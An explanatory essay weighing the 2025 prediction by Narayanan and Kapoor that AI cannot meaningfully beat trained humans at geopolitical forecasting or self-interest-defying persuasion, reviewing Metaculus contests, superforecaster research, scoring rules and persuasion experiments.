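# Can AI outperform trained humans at forecasting and persuasion?

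## The 2025 prediction and how forecasting and persuasion are measured

Forecasting here means putting a probability on an event before anyone knows the outcome, such as a 70% chance that a government falls by June. Persuasion means changing what other people believe or do by talking or writing to them. Both are old human skills with recognised experts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now attempt both, and researchers have begun to run contests between them and human experts.

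In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, predicted that AI would have little room to outperform trained people at forecasting and persuasion. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as another powerful technology rather than a superintelligence in the making. They argue that machines far outperform people at chess because it rewards fast calculation, which few real-world tasks do. In many other tasks, including forecasting and persuasion, they think chance limits what anyone can achieve and trained people already work close to that limit.

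Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They particularly have in mind teams of people, especially those with "simple automated tools". They set no date. Their claim is about the limit of AI performance rather than the pace of progress, so a single good enough AI system could refute it, but it could never be fully confirmed by repeated human wins.

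*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, already lists these predictions as falsified or soon to be falsified. Whether that is fair depends a good deal on how the predictions are worded.

### What the wording leaves open

The prediction depends mostly on the word "meaningfully", which Narayanan and Kapoor don't quantify. They concede that the prediction needs some care to make precise, and they are unsure how much to allow for what they call minor human limitations, namely limited patience in persuaders and poor calibration in forecasters. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) This matters because if an AI system wins by being better calibrated or by never tiring of replying, a defender can attribute the win to a minor limitation and keep the prediction. A critic will answer that the AI still outperformed humans.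 The critic seems to have the stronger argument, since someone who needs an accurate forecast does not much care why the human forecast was worse.

Including teams makes the prediction harder to fulfill, because the pooled forecast of several people is usually more accurate than most of their individual forecasts. But anyone can pool AI forecasts too, and the essay leaves unclear whether a team of people should compete against one AI system or several.

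"Simple automated tools" is vaguer still. A spreadsheet or a script that averages forecasts surely qualifies, but a chatbot that searches the news may not. This matters in practice because human forecasters already have access to AI. Reporting on its contest for the second quarter of 2025, the forecasting platform Metaculus noted that its human professionals had better AI tools than before, though those it asked credited their improvement more to learning to work as a team. If people rely heavily on a language model and then beat a language model, the result is better evidence of how people and AI perform together than of the limits of either.

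The prediction is about geopolitics, but much of the evidence is about other subjects. The typical questions Metaculus lists from its spring 2026 tournament include how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. The tournament's questions ranged from elections and nuclear risk to sport and cryptocurrencies. An AI system could win overall on such a mix and still lose on the geopolitical questions.

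The condition about self-interest likewise limits the prediction about persuasion, and it is the more demanding of the two conditions. Most experiments ask people for their opinion on a policy, which they can change without giving anything up. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize an earlier evaluation of dangerous capabilities in language models on these grounds. Some of its tests only asked people whether they believed a claim. Others asked them to give up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity voluntarily. One could add that self-interest is hard to judge from outside. Someone who gives away £20 and is glad of it has arguably not acted against their interest, whereas someone persuaded by a stranger to wire over their savings clearly has. An ethics board would be very unlikely to approve an experiment that tried to produce the second outcome.

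### Who counts as a trained human

The best-known trained forecasters are the superforecasters. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, launched a public forecasting tournament. According to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021), the tournament began with five teams and included about 500 questions over four years, and IARPA eliminated teams that missed its accuracy targets. After two years the only team left was Good Judgment, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led from the University of Pennsylvania.

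*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how that team found its best people. The team began the first year with more than 2,000 volunteers and randomly assigned them to different kinds of training and to work alone or in groups. The training took about 45 minutes. The better version taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Training made forecasts measurably more accurate over the whole year. Working in teams also helped.

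Mellers and colleagues then put the 60 top performers, roughly the best 2%, into five teams of twelve. This tested whether luck or skill had produced their first-year scores. If it was luck, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second year. Instead, they beat every other group by a wide margin. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a later paper on the same strategy, reports two consecutive years without the expected decline.

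A "trained" forecaster can therefore be someone who received forty-five minutes of instruction, or a superforecaster who was first selected through the tournament and then worked with elite teammates.

The other group that appears throughout the evidence is the Pro forecasters of Metaculus, a website where anyone can post probabilities for public questions. Metaculus selects and pays Pros for their track record and for a history of explaining their reasoning clearly. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch objects to treating them as equivalent to superforecasters. Hatch speaks for Good Judgment Inc., the company that now certifies superforecasters. He argues that superforecasting is a particular team-based process that gets its accuracy from combining a diverse group of trained people, and that the term doesn't simply mean being good at forecasting. Candidates must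 answer at least 100 questions on the company's public site before it will consider certifying them.

Metaculus replied on 8 July 2026 that every Pro has at least 176 resolved questions, that the median Pro has over 900, and that by its own estimate all of them have ranked in the top 0.1% of forecasters on the platform. It also runs its Pros in teams and combines their views. These question counts are not quite comparable with Hatch's 100, because 100 questions only make a person eligible for the certificate. Both companies also have a commercial interest, since Good Judgment owns the trademark on "Superforecaster" and Metaculus offers its Pros for hire. Only a contest in which both groups answered the same questions would settle which is better, and neither company cites one.

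This dispute has limited bearing on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction, because pros are trained humans on any ordinary reading of the term. A system that beat pros would count against the prediction, even though that result would not show that the system could beat superforecasters.

Whether an AI outperforms humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports how one of its own bots (programs that use language models to research questions and give probabilities without human help) placed in an open tournament that spring. The bot came 33rd out of 1,130 people, within the top 3%. With the same forecasts, it also came 33rd among the 54 people who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

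There is no certificate or settled ranking for persuasion, so researchers have had to find their own experts. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited several kinds, along with a baseline group of 132 ordinary online workers. They ran a four-round elimination tournament among another 1,154 workers and kept 87 of the best, an idea they acknowledge borrowing from the superforecasters. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinal of a major international competition, including four world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone outside the baseline group competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain their failures.

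These are serious opponents, though Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. None of these groups trained for the task in the prediction, which is getting people to act against their own interest. Debaters practise winning arguments, and canvassers practise raising money for causes that people mostly approve of. Nobody recruited fraudsters, who do the predicted task professionally.

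### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, because a forecast of 70% can't simply be marked right or wrong. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's result is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25.

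Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% can expect a worse score of 0.25, and one who hedges at 60% can expect 0.22. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Even a forecaster who knew the exact chance could not expect to do better than 0.21, and this remaining error is called irreducible error.

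Some researchers, including Mellers and colleagues, use a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for both "yes" and "no" and so runs from 0 to 2. Halving their scores makes them comparable with most recent ones. After halving, the superforecasters in Mellers and colleagues' study scored roughly 0.13 on forecasts they made in the first week of a question, while trained people in ordinary teams scored 0.20. In the last week, the scores were about 0.04 and 0.08. When people made their forecasts mattered about as much as how skilled they were, because everyone does better when the answer is nearer. A fair comparison therefore has to use forecasts that both sides made at the same time.

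A Brier score can mislead when quoted alone because it depends on how hard the questions were. In the early 2025 Metaculus contest mentioned above, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". A program that used only this fact and answered 20% every time would have scored 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Scores from two different sets of questions are therefore not comparable unless they are corrected for difficulty.

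Metaculus gets round the problem by comparing forecasters only on questions that they share. Its peer score starts from the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formula as

peer score = 100 × (ln *p* − ln *G*),

where *p* is the forecaster's probability for the true outcome and *G* is the geometric mean of everyone else's. Zero is average, a positive score is better than average, and the scores of all forecasters on a question add up to zero. A head-to-head score is the same thing with only two sides, which may be single forecasters or pooled teams, and with both forecasts taken at one moment.

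Suppose one side gave an event a probability of 0.8, the other gave it 0.6, and the event happened. The first side's head-to-head score is 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29, and the second side's is about −29. If the event had not happened, the forecasts would have given the true outcome probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, and the first side would have scored 100 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about −69. Because the bolder forecast loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right, its average score is positive only if the event's real chance is above about 71%.

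An average lead of 20 points on this scale means that the better side typically put about 22% more probability on what happened than the other side did, and a lead of one point means about 1% more. Metaculus offers 12.9 as a guide to a good peer score on its open site. This is the average peer score of its Community Prediction, the pooled forecast of all its users. The guide does not apply directly to a tournament of bots, because a peer score depends on who the other players are.

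### Measuring a change of mind

Persuasion is measured differently from forecasting because there is no outcome to wait for. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues on political attitudes, people first rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. The software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, or to a neutral chat with an AI about a non-political topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards everyone rated the same stance again.

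Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference afterwards must come from the conversation. The neutral chat controls for reasons other than persuasion that ratings can shift, such as people answering differently the second time or being in a better mood after a pleasant exchange. Suppose that agreement starts at 40 in every group and ends at 52 after talking to a persuader, but at 42 after the neutral chat. The persuasive effect is then 10 percentage points, not 12. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier study that Hackenburg also led, also defines the effect as the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards. The researchers also adjust for where each person started and for the issue under discussion.

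An effect of 10 points is an average movement along a scale, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. Everyone could have shifted a little, or a few people could have shifted a lot while the rest did not move.

Studies need to measure behaviour separately from opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared persuasive conversations with neutral ones about topics such as recycling and artificial sweeteners. One outcome was whether people signed real petitions. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give away any part of a £1 bonus, so one percentage point equals a penny per person. They themselves describe the stakes as low. The choice involves real money, unlike a rating on an opinion scale, but it is still far from acting against one's own interest.

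### Why the questions must be live, and numerous

The easiest way to test a forecasting system is a backtest, in which researchers ask it questions whose answers are already known and try to keep it from seeing those answers. The answers can still reach the system, a problem called leakage. A language model's training data may include the outcome, or its search tool may return an article updated after the event.

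Researchers grew wary in 2024, after the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, announced a forecasting bot in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. The Center had tested the bot on past Metaculus questions, limiting which news articles it could see. Critics on LessWrong were unconvinced. One, in the discussion recorded in *AI forecasting bots incoming*, asked how the developers had dealt with contamination and offered bets that the bot would do worse on questions about the future. Metaculus cites the same worry about contamination as a reason for running its own contests on live questions, whose answers nobody knows yet.

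A live contest prevents the outcome from leaking to the bots, but it doesn't prevent every other kind of cheating. In its 2025 contest, Metaculus released a new question every two hours and kept each open to the bots for only two hours. It also hid the Pros' forecasts, because copying an expert doesn't show that a bot can forecast. Hatch asks for similar conditions in a contest with superforecasters: the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules for both sides, and enough questions for a meaningful result.

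Comparing forecasters reliably takes many questions, because the score on any one question is mostly noise, as the swing from +29 to −69 in the example above suggests. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pro team led the bot team by 20 points on 93 shared questions, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) from about 11 to 29. The Pros were clearly ahead, but the intervals for successive quarters overlapped, so Metaculus could not tell whether the gap had narrowed or widened over the year.

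### Matching, beating and far exceeding

By spring 2026 the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points over 99 questions, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* put the bots' score between −4.87 and +2.37. That range includes zero, so the contest did not show that the Pros were better. Metaculus warns against calling the result a tie. The data fit a modest human lead and a small AI lead about as well as they fit equality. If scores stayed equally scattered, it would take more than 800 questions to distinguish a 1.25-point lead from chance.

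Failing to find a difference is thus weaker evidence than showing a match. To show that AI matches trained people, researchers must decide in advance how small a gap is negligible, then collect enough data for the whole confidence interval to fit within that gap. To show that AI beats them, the interval must lie entirely on the side of zero that favors AI, and with thousands of questions or conversations even a trivial lead will pass that test. To show that AI far exceeds them, the interval must clear a margin that people agree is large.

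The 2025 prediction should have defined that margin when it used the word "meaningfully". Setting a margin is no easier for persuasion. If an expert moves people by 8 points on a 100-point scale and an AI system moves them by 12, the AI's lead can be described as four points or as a 50% larger effect, which sounds much more impressive. If the AI only matched the expert, the prediction would hold. A large and well-measured lead would refute it, provided that the task was forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interest. With a narrow but certain lead, both sides could claim that the same numbers proved them right.

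## The case that trained people are already near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor reach their prediction by contrasting chess with most real-world tasks. Computers are now so far ahead at chess that a person playing with a program's help can hardly do better than accept its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this lead to speed, which they think matters in few real-world tasks. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people control the rest.

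Slides from a talk by Narayanan, posted by the World Bank, list three kinds of limits on human ability: computational (as in chess), intrinsic (writing) and knowledge (medical research). Election forecasting seems to face a knowledge limit, because some of the facts that will decide the election do not exist yet, and an intrinsic one, because the result depends partly on luck. Thinking faster would not help much with either limit.

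*AI is not normal technology* disputes the idea that chess is special because it is fast. It says speed was not the obstacle in predicting the shapes of proteins, where by its figures people got stuck at about 40% accuracy and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Nor is speed the obstacle in proving theorems, where AI systems have found new proofs for problems that people had worked on for years. This is a good objection, but it is weaker against the claim that trained people are near the limit in forecasting. A theorem is either provable or not, and a protein usually folds into much the same shape each time, so a better method can keep getting closer to the answer. An election six months away may not have a settled answer to find, so the best argument for a limit in forecasting starts from chance.

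### The arithmetic of irreducible error

Suppose an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster gives it a probability *f*. If the event happens, the forecaster's Brier score is (1 − *f*)². If it does not, the score is *f*². Weighting each by how likely it is gives an expected score of *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*². Multiplied out, this comes to *p* − 2*pf* + *f*², which is the same as

expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

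The first term is the irreducible error. It does not contain *f*, so the forecaster cannot change it. The second term is the penalty for misjudging the probability, and it is zero when *f* equals *p*.

If two events have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, their irreducible errors are 0.09 and 0.24, which average 0.165. A forecaster whose estimates are both off by 0.1 would have an average error of 0.175. Perfect judgment would reduce that error by 0.01, or about 6%. An AI system with perfect judgment would beat this forecaster in any long enough contest, but a 6% improvement may not count as "meaningfully" better.

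Because the penalty is squared, the first reductions in error improve the score the most. Someone who is off by 0.2 on both events scores 0.205. Halving that error to 0.1 lowers the score by 0.03, while eliminating the rest lowers it by only 0.01. If trained people have already made the large improvements, even a much better forecaster can score only slightly better than they do.

The weak point is the phrase "true probability", because probabilities depend on what a forecaster could know. Suppose 60% of a large group of events happen. A forecaster who can't tell the events apart should give each one a probability of 0.6 and can expect to score 0.24. Someone with better information might see that half of them have a 90% chance and the other half a 30% chance. The irreducible errors for the two halves are 0.09 and 0.21, so the floor falls to their average, 0.15. The first forecaster was well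 short of the best possible score despite being perfectly calibrated.

The lowest error any forecaster can achieve also falls as an event gets nearer. Mellers and colleagues' superforecasters scored much better in the last week of a question than in the first, largely because news had come out that nobody could have known at the start.

The formula proves that any given state of knowledge has a floor, but it can't show how much lower the floor would be for a forecaster who noticed more or reasoned better. Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure that difference either. The critic on LessWrong doubts that people, given their limited understanding, can judge how random the world is. That doubt is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who is confident that the world is more predictable than it looks.

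### Football, baseball and films

Daniel Reeves defended the idea of a limit in July 2026 in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, an issue of his newsletter AGI Friday. He expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things eventually, but at best slightly superhuman at forecasting, because he thinks most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. Weather is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow until they make the forecast useless. In a game between two top teams, he argues, knowing who is at home helps a little and reading the star players' posts adds a tiny amount, but there is almost nothing else to know.

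In a footnote, Reeves limits this claim to the next couple of years and says it may not hold for an actual superintelligence. That makes it narrower than Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, which has no time limit.

Reeves relies on a study he helped write at Yahoo! Research, *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010). Goel and colleagues asked how much better prediction markets are than cruder methods, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked which method did best. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 92 cents implies a 92% chance. Economists had good reason to think such markets would be hard to beat, since anyone who knows that a price is wrong can make money by trading until it is right.

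They used 7,152 American football games, 19,633 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films. For football they compared two betting markets with two polls and two formulas. One poll was a contest with cash prizes. For the other, they asked 100 online workers a week for their opinions, at three cents a prediction whether right or wrong. The cruder formula gave the home team a 58% chance in every game. The better one also used the teams' recent records:

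chance of a home win = 0.58 + (*H* − *V*)/2,

where *H* and *V* are the shares of their last 16 games that the home team and the visitors had won. If the home team had won 12 of 16 and the visitors 4 of 16, the formula gives 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.25)/2 = 0.83. It takes no account of injuries, weather or anything else about the game.

For films, the simple model used only the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it in the week before release. The table gives each method's typical error, which is the square root of its average squared error.

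| What was predicted | Market | Simple model | Cruder baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football: final points difference | 13.3 | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| Baseball: chance of a home win | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Films: opening revenue (log scale) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.90 |

The market beat the simple model by about 3% in football and 6% in films, and the two tied to two decimal places in baseball. The prize contest came within 1% of the football market. The market's lead over the model would be roughly 6% in football and 11% in films if measured by Brier score, which leaves the errors squared.

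Nevada gamblers bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008, so many people had a financial reason to look for errors in the market's forecasts. Goel and colleagues tried to improve those forecasts by adjusting for which teams were playing and which side was the favourite, but the error stayed at 13.3 points. They also worried that football teams are too evenly matched for differences in forecasting skill to show, so they repeated the comparison on the 37% of games in which a team with a winning record met one with a losing record. In those games, the two markets were off by 13.0 and 13.2 points, and the simple formula was off by 13.5.

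Chance is the natural explanation for most of the remaining error when methods that use such different amounts of information are so similar in accuracy. But the methods could all be missing the same things. The study can't rule this out, because it included no forecaster who was much better than the market.

People can sometimes forecast better than markets do. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes a two-season forecasting tournament in which market prices were more accurate than a plain average of people's forecasts. But teams of forecasters beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the result for under- or overconfidence.

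### Whether sport is a fair test

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Reeves in August 2026 in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. His main objection is that people design sports to be unpredictable, but nobody designs world affairs that way. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams equal, and put equal numbers of players on a symmetrical field, because nobody would watch a sport in which the tallest player automatically won. Alexander suggests that the best team in a league might still lose to the worst team one time in ten, whereas a forecaster can be at least 99% sure that the United States will not bomb Canada next month.

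Alexander also thinks the market's lead looks small only because of what Goel and colleagues compared it with. Knowing which teams were playing and how good they were cut the error in football predictions by 0.8 points on the scoreboard (Alexander mistakenly calls these percentage points), and the market cut it by another 0.4. The market's further improvement was therefore half as large as the improvement from the most important facts about the game. For films, the simple model already took into account whether a film was a blockbuster on thousands of screens or an independent film on three.

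Alexander then compares the football markets with the Metaculus Pros. The markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by about 0.04 Brier points, while the Pros beat it by about 0.13 on questions that he describes as mostly geopolitical. The Pros removed about three times as much uncertainty, so the results from sport don't show how much people can remove in general.

That comparison probably overstates the difference. In the early 2025 Metaculus contest, so many questions resolved "no" that always answering 20% would have scored 0.16, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. If the questions behind Alexander's figure resolved "no" about as often, about 0.09 of the Pros' 0.13 improvement would come from that base rate and only 0.04 from knowledge of particular events. The football markets did about 0.03 better than the formula that always favoured the home team. The Pros would still have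 removed about a quarter of the error left by the simple baseline, compared with about an eighth for the markets, so Alexander's point still holds, but less strongly.

We can't tell from either figure how much of the remaining error anyone could remove. Experts can be close to the limit even in a field that is more predictable than football. Alexander seems to accept this, since he takes the 2010 study as a reason not to expect miracles and gives only about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people. Goel (2010), a short summary of the study, had already conceded that markets might have a larger advantage in other fields.

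Alexander looked for newer evidence by having an AI coding tool repeat the study on recent sports bets from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. The tool reported almost the same small lead, even though people now bet far larger sums. That would favour Reeves, but Alexander could not follow the tool's reasoning and does not vouch for the result.

The weather comparison is less one-sided than Reeves suggests. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander agrees that nobody can forecast the weather six months ahead. But six-day forecasts have improved a great deal since 1990, and meteorologists can tell months in advance whether a strong El Niño is likely. Chaos guarantees that forecasting has a limit somewhere, and people in 1990 could easily have thought they had already reached it.

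If Reeves is right, AI scores should level off at or slightly above those of the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results on the institute's forecasting benchmark that fit parity better than a clear AI lead. Those results are consistent with a plateau, but also with AI scores that are still rising and happen to be passing the human level.

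### Why persuasion might have a ceiling too

Narayanan and Kapoor give much less argument for their prediction about persuasion than for the one about forecasting. They class both as tasks with high irreducible error, but persuasion has no equivalent of the formula above, and it is mathematically possible for a persuader to succeed every time. Any limit would come from how people respond to persuasion, and only experiments can find it.

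There is still a reasonable case that persuasion has a limit when the listener has a lot to lose. Someone whom a stranger asks to hand over their savings has a reason to refuse, however the request is worded. They may wonder why the stranger is so keen, and they can put off the decision or ring a friend. Explaining the proposal better may even backfire, because it makes the potential loss clearer. A persuader can hide that loss, but human swindlers know how to do that too. On this view, the listener's caution is the main limit on a good persuader, and an AI system would face the same caution.

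Research on political advertising supports the idea that professionals find people hard to persuade. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), the political scientists Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In 59 experiments over 29 weeks, they randomly assigned people to watch either campaign advertisements from that week or one for car insurance, then asked them to rate the candidates and say how they would vote.

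On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points in the intended direction on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1% of the scale's range. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which Coppock and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect hides large effects that cancel out, as it would if an advertisement won over some people and repelled others. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree, and it made little difference whether an advertisement attacked or promoted a candidate or whether viewers lived in a closely contested state. Large differences would have meant that a persuader who matched the message to the person could do far better than the average suggests, and AI can tailor messages cheaply. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight mistakes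 in the paper but changes none of its conclusions. One correction lowers the largest effect in any week from more than 0.5 points to 0.43.

Those experiments measured what people said just after watching. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured votes, in a field experiment with advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times. They found that the effect on the Democratic vote share was again small. They also cite earlier research in which the effects of political messages faded quickly.

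The results from Coppock and colleagues are good evidence that mass political messages have small effects, but rather indirect evidence about what a skilled conversation partner could achieve. An advertisement is a weak form of persuasion because it can't respond to objections, and most Americans already had firm views on Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. A conversation about an unfamiliar subject leaves much more room for persuasion. The study also compared broad groups of viewers rather than testing messages written for one person. So the difficulty professionals have in changing opinions doesn't show that nobody could persuade people to do things that require real sacrifice.

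Coppock points out in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that even effects this small could decide a close election. An AI system that was only slightly more persuasive than a human campaigner might therefore matter in practice without refuting the prediction.

### What a limit would imply about other skills

Alexander and Reeves disagree about how much the result matters. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander writes that he has thought about Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction on forecasting longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. He calls it a great test case. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops, he thinks there may be something special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least for the near future. If AI goes far beyond that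 level, he would expect the same in other skills. He thinks the answer should be clear within two years.

Reeves thinks this gives Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit. He compares their prediction to a claim that AI will never beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. The claim would be true, but nobody should take comfort from it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as the exception among human skills, whereas Reeves thinks the exception is forecasting and that chess, mathematics and programming show what is coming in most fields.

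The formula supports Reeves on this point. The irreducible error *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the uncertainty of the event, so it is zero when the answer is already fixed, as with a mathematical proof or a working program. If AI forecasters stopped improving because the remaining error was due to chance, that would not be a reason to expect AI to stop improving at mathematics. Alexander's inference holds only if AI stalls at the human level on a task where better performance is clearly possible.

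Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that forecasting matters far more than Candy Land. Governments and companies must constantly guess how others will react to their actions. If nobody can forecast much better than trained people, even a brilliant planner will often misjudge a plan's consequences. This would limit what AI could achieve in much of politics and business, though it could still gain an advantage by being faster and cheaper.

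Persuasion may be a better test of the wider theory than forecasting. Reeves tentatively accepts it as a meaningful test, although he doubts that AI is already superhuman at persuasion. No formula sets the limit on persuasion, so if AI kept failing to outdo human experts, the failure would be harder to dismiss as luck.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have revisited the prediction since the 2026 results. *At a glance*, their list of their main essays up to August 2026, has no title about forecasting or persuasion after the original essay. Narayanan defended the broader view that many bottlenecks will spread AI's effects over decades in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk.

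Much of that broader view does not depend on the prediction. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their argument about jobs depends on how slowly organisations adopt new technology, and their argument about misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The prediction matters more to their views on control. The original essay argues that AI will be much easier to control if it is not meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. An AI system that could reliably talk people into acting against their own interests would undermine that argument, even if AI took decades to change the economy.

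## The case that AI will go well beyond trained people

People who expect AI to forecast far better than humans mostly accept that chance limits accuracy, but they doubt that trained people are close to that limit. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, argues this against Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project, whose team includes Scott Alexander, is also behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon far exceeds human ability. The group agrees that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level, or even to think that a single human level exists.

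Part of the argument is that the apparent limit of forecasting has repeatedly been surpassed. Someone looking for that limit in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits, in 2010 to individual superforecasters, and in 2020 to teams of superforecasters without software. This history is a good reason to doubt that the current leader is the best possible, but it doesn't show how large the next improvement will be. It could be small, as in sprinting, where records usually fall by hundredths of a second. The group concedes that forecasting may not have much room left for improvement and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

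The group also points out that natural selection did not favor low Brier scores in our ancestors, so it would be surprising if human brains were the best possible forecasters. That seems right about individual brains, but Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about trained teams.

### What better information could do

A stronger argument is that irreducible error depends on what the forecaster knows. In the earlier example, splitting a group of 60% events equally into 90% cases and 30% cases lowered the floor from 0.24 to 0.15. There is a general rule behind those numbers. If *m* is the average probability and *q* is the better-informed forecaster's probability for each event, then

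new floor = average of *q*(1 − *q*) = *m*(1 − *m*) − variance of *q*.

The variance is the average squared distance between *q* and *m*. In both halves of the group, *q* is 0.3 away from 0.6, so the variance is 0.09, which equals the drop in the floor.

Because the distance is squared, small insights barely lower the floor. A clue that splits the same events into 70% and 50% cases lowers it only from 0.24 to 0.23. To forecast far better than trained people, an AI system would have to find information that sharply separates events those people consider about equally likely. The dispute is therefore largely about whether such information exists and whether anyone could get it.

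In The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Dan Schwarz, whose company FutureSearch sells AI forecasts, estimates that more than 80% of the work of forecasting is research and reasoning about the present, which anyone could in principle check today. If he is right, a forecaster who knew more about the present could do noticeably better, and AI reads much faster than people. When Scott Alexander tried FutureSearch's system for his July post on Astral Codex Ten, it took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8.

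Schwarz also expects AI to notice patterns that no person could. He reports that human superforecasters tend to disagree, and think their own work is so close to optimal that any improvement will be tiny. Schwarz admits that he can't prove them wrong. Both sides have an interest in being right, and his is commercial.

Reading more can't reveal a decision that only two people know about, and it may not even reveal the motives behind public decisions. Schwarz describes an April 2026 FutureSearch comparison in which leading models still understood politicians less well than human experts did. An expert asked whether a bill would pass might realise that the president needed it to save face before a conference, while a model would miss this completely. Since people can already make such inferences, this is a weakness in the models rather than evidence about the limit of forecasting.

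Alexander's example of a question that more intelligence could settle is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who truly understood AI would know how far the technology could go, and someone who truly understood economics would know whether cheap machine labour replaces workers or makes them more valuable. He suggests that for someone who understood both, almost nothing about the answer would be left to chance. This seems too strong, because the answer also depends on two decades of elections, laws and possibly wars, and many of the people who will shape them are still at school.

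### Alexander's estimates of the ceiling

Alexander tried to quantify the limit in August 2026, in the Astral Codex Ten post that also replied to Reeves. He used a scale based on Metaculus results that works somewhat like chess ratings, with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, at zero. Guessing 50% every time scores about −20. The best chatbots without special software score about 20, the best AI forecasting systems about 30, and the Metaculus Pros about 35. A perfect forecaster would score 100.

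Alexander says all these reference points are approximate and some are guesses from rough arithmetic, for which he relied increasingly on AI. He attributes perfection's score of exactly 100 to coincidence and generous rounding. He calls the group at 35, the Metaculus Pros, professional superforecasters, but Hatch insists that they are not superforecasters. If certified superforecasters are better than the Pros, the best people are already closer to perfection than the scale implies.

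He asked how far AI would get if it improved on the best people by as much as some earlier advance had improved on what came before it.

Alexander gets his lowest ceiling, 56, by supposing that AI will beat the best people by as much as prediction markets beat simple models in the 2010 study by Goel and colleagues. He doesn't show how he converted that lead into a score, and 56 looks generous. For football and films, the markets' squared error was roughly 6% to 11% lower than the models'. If AI closed the same share of the gap between the Pros' 35 and a perfect 100, it would score about 39 to 42.

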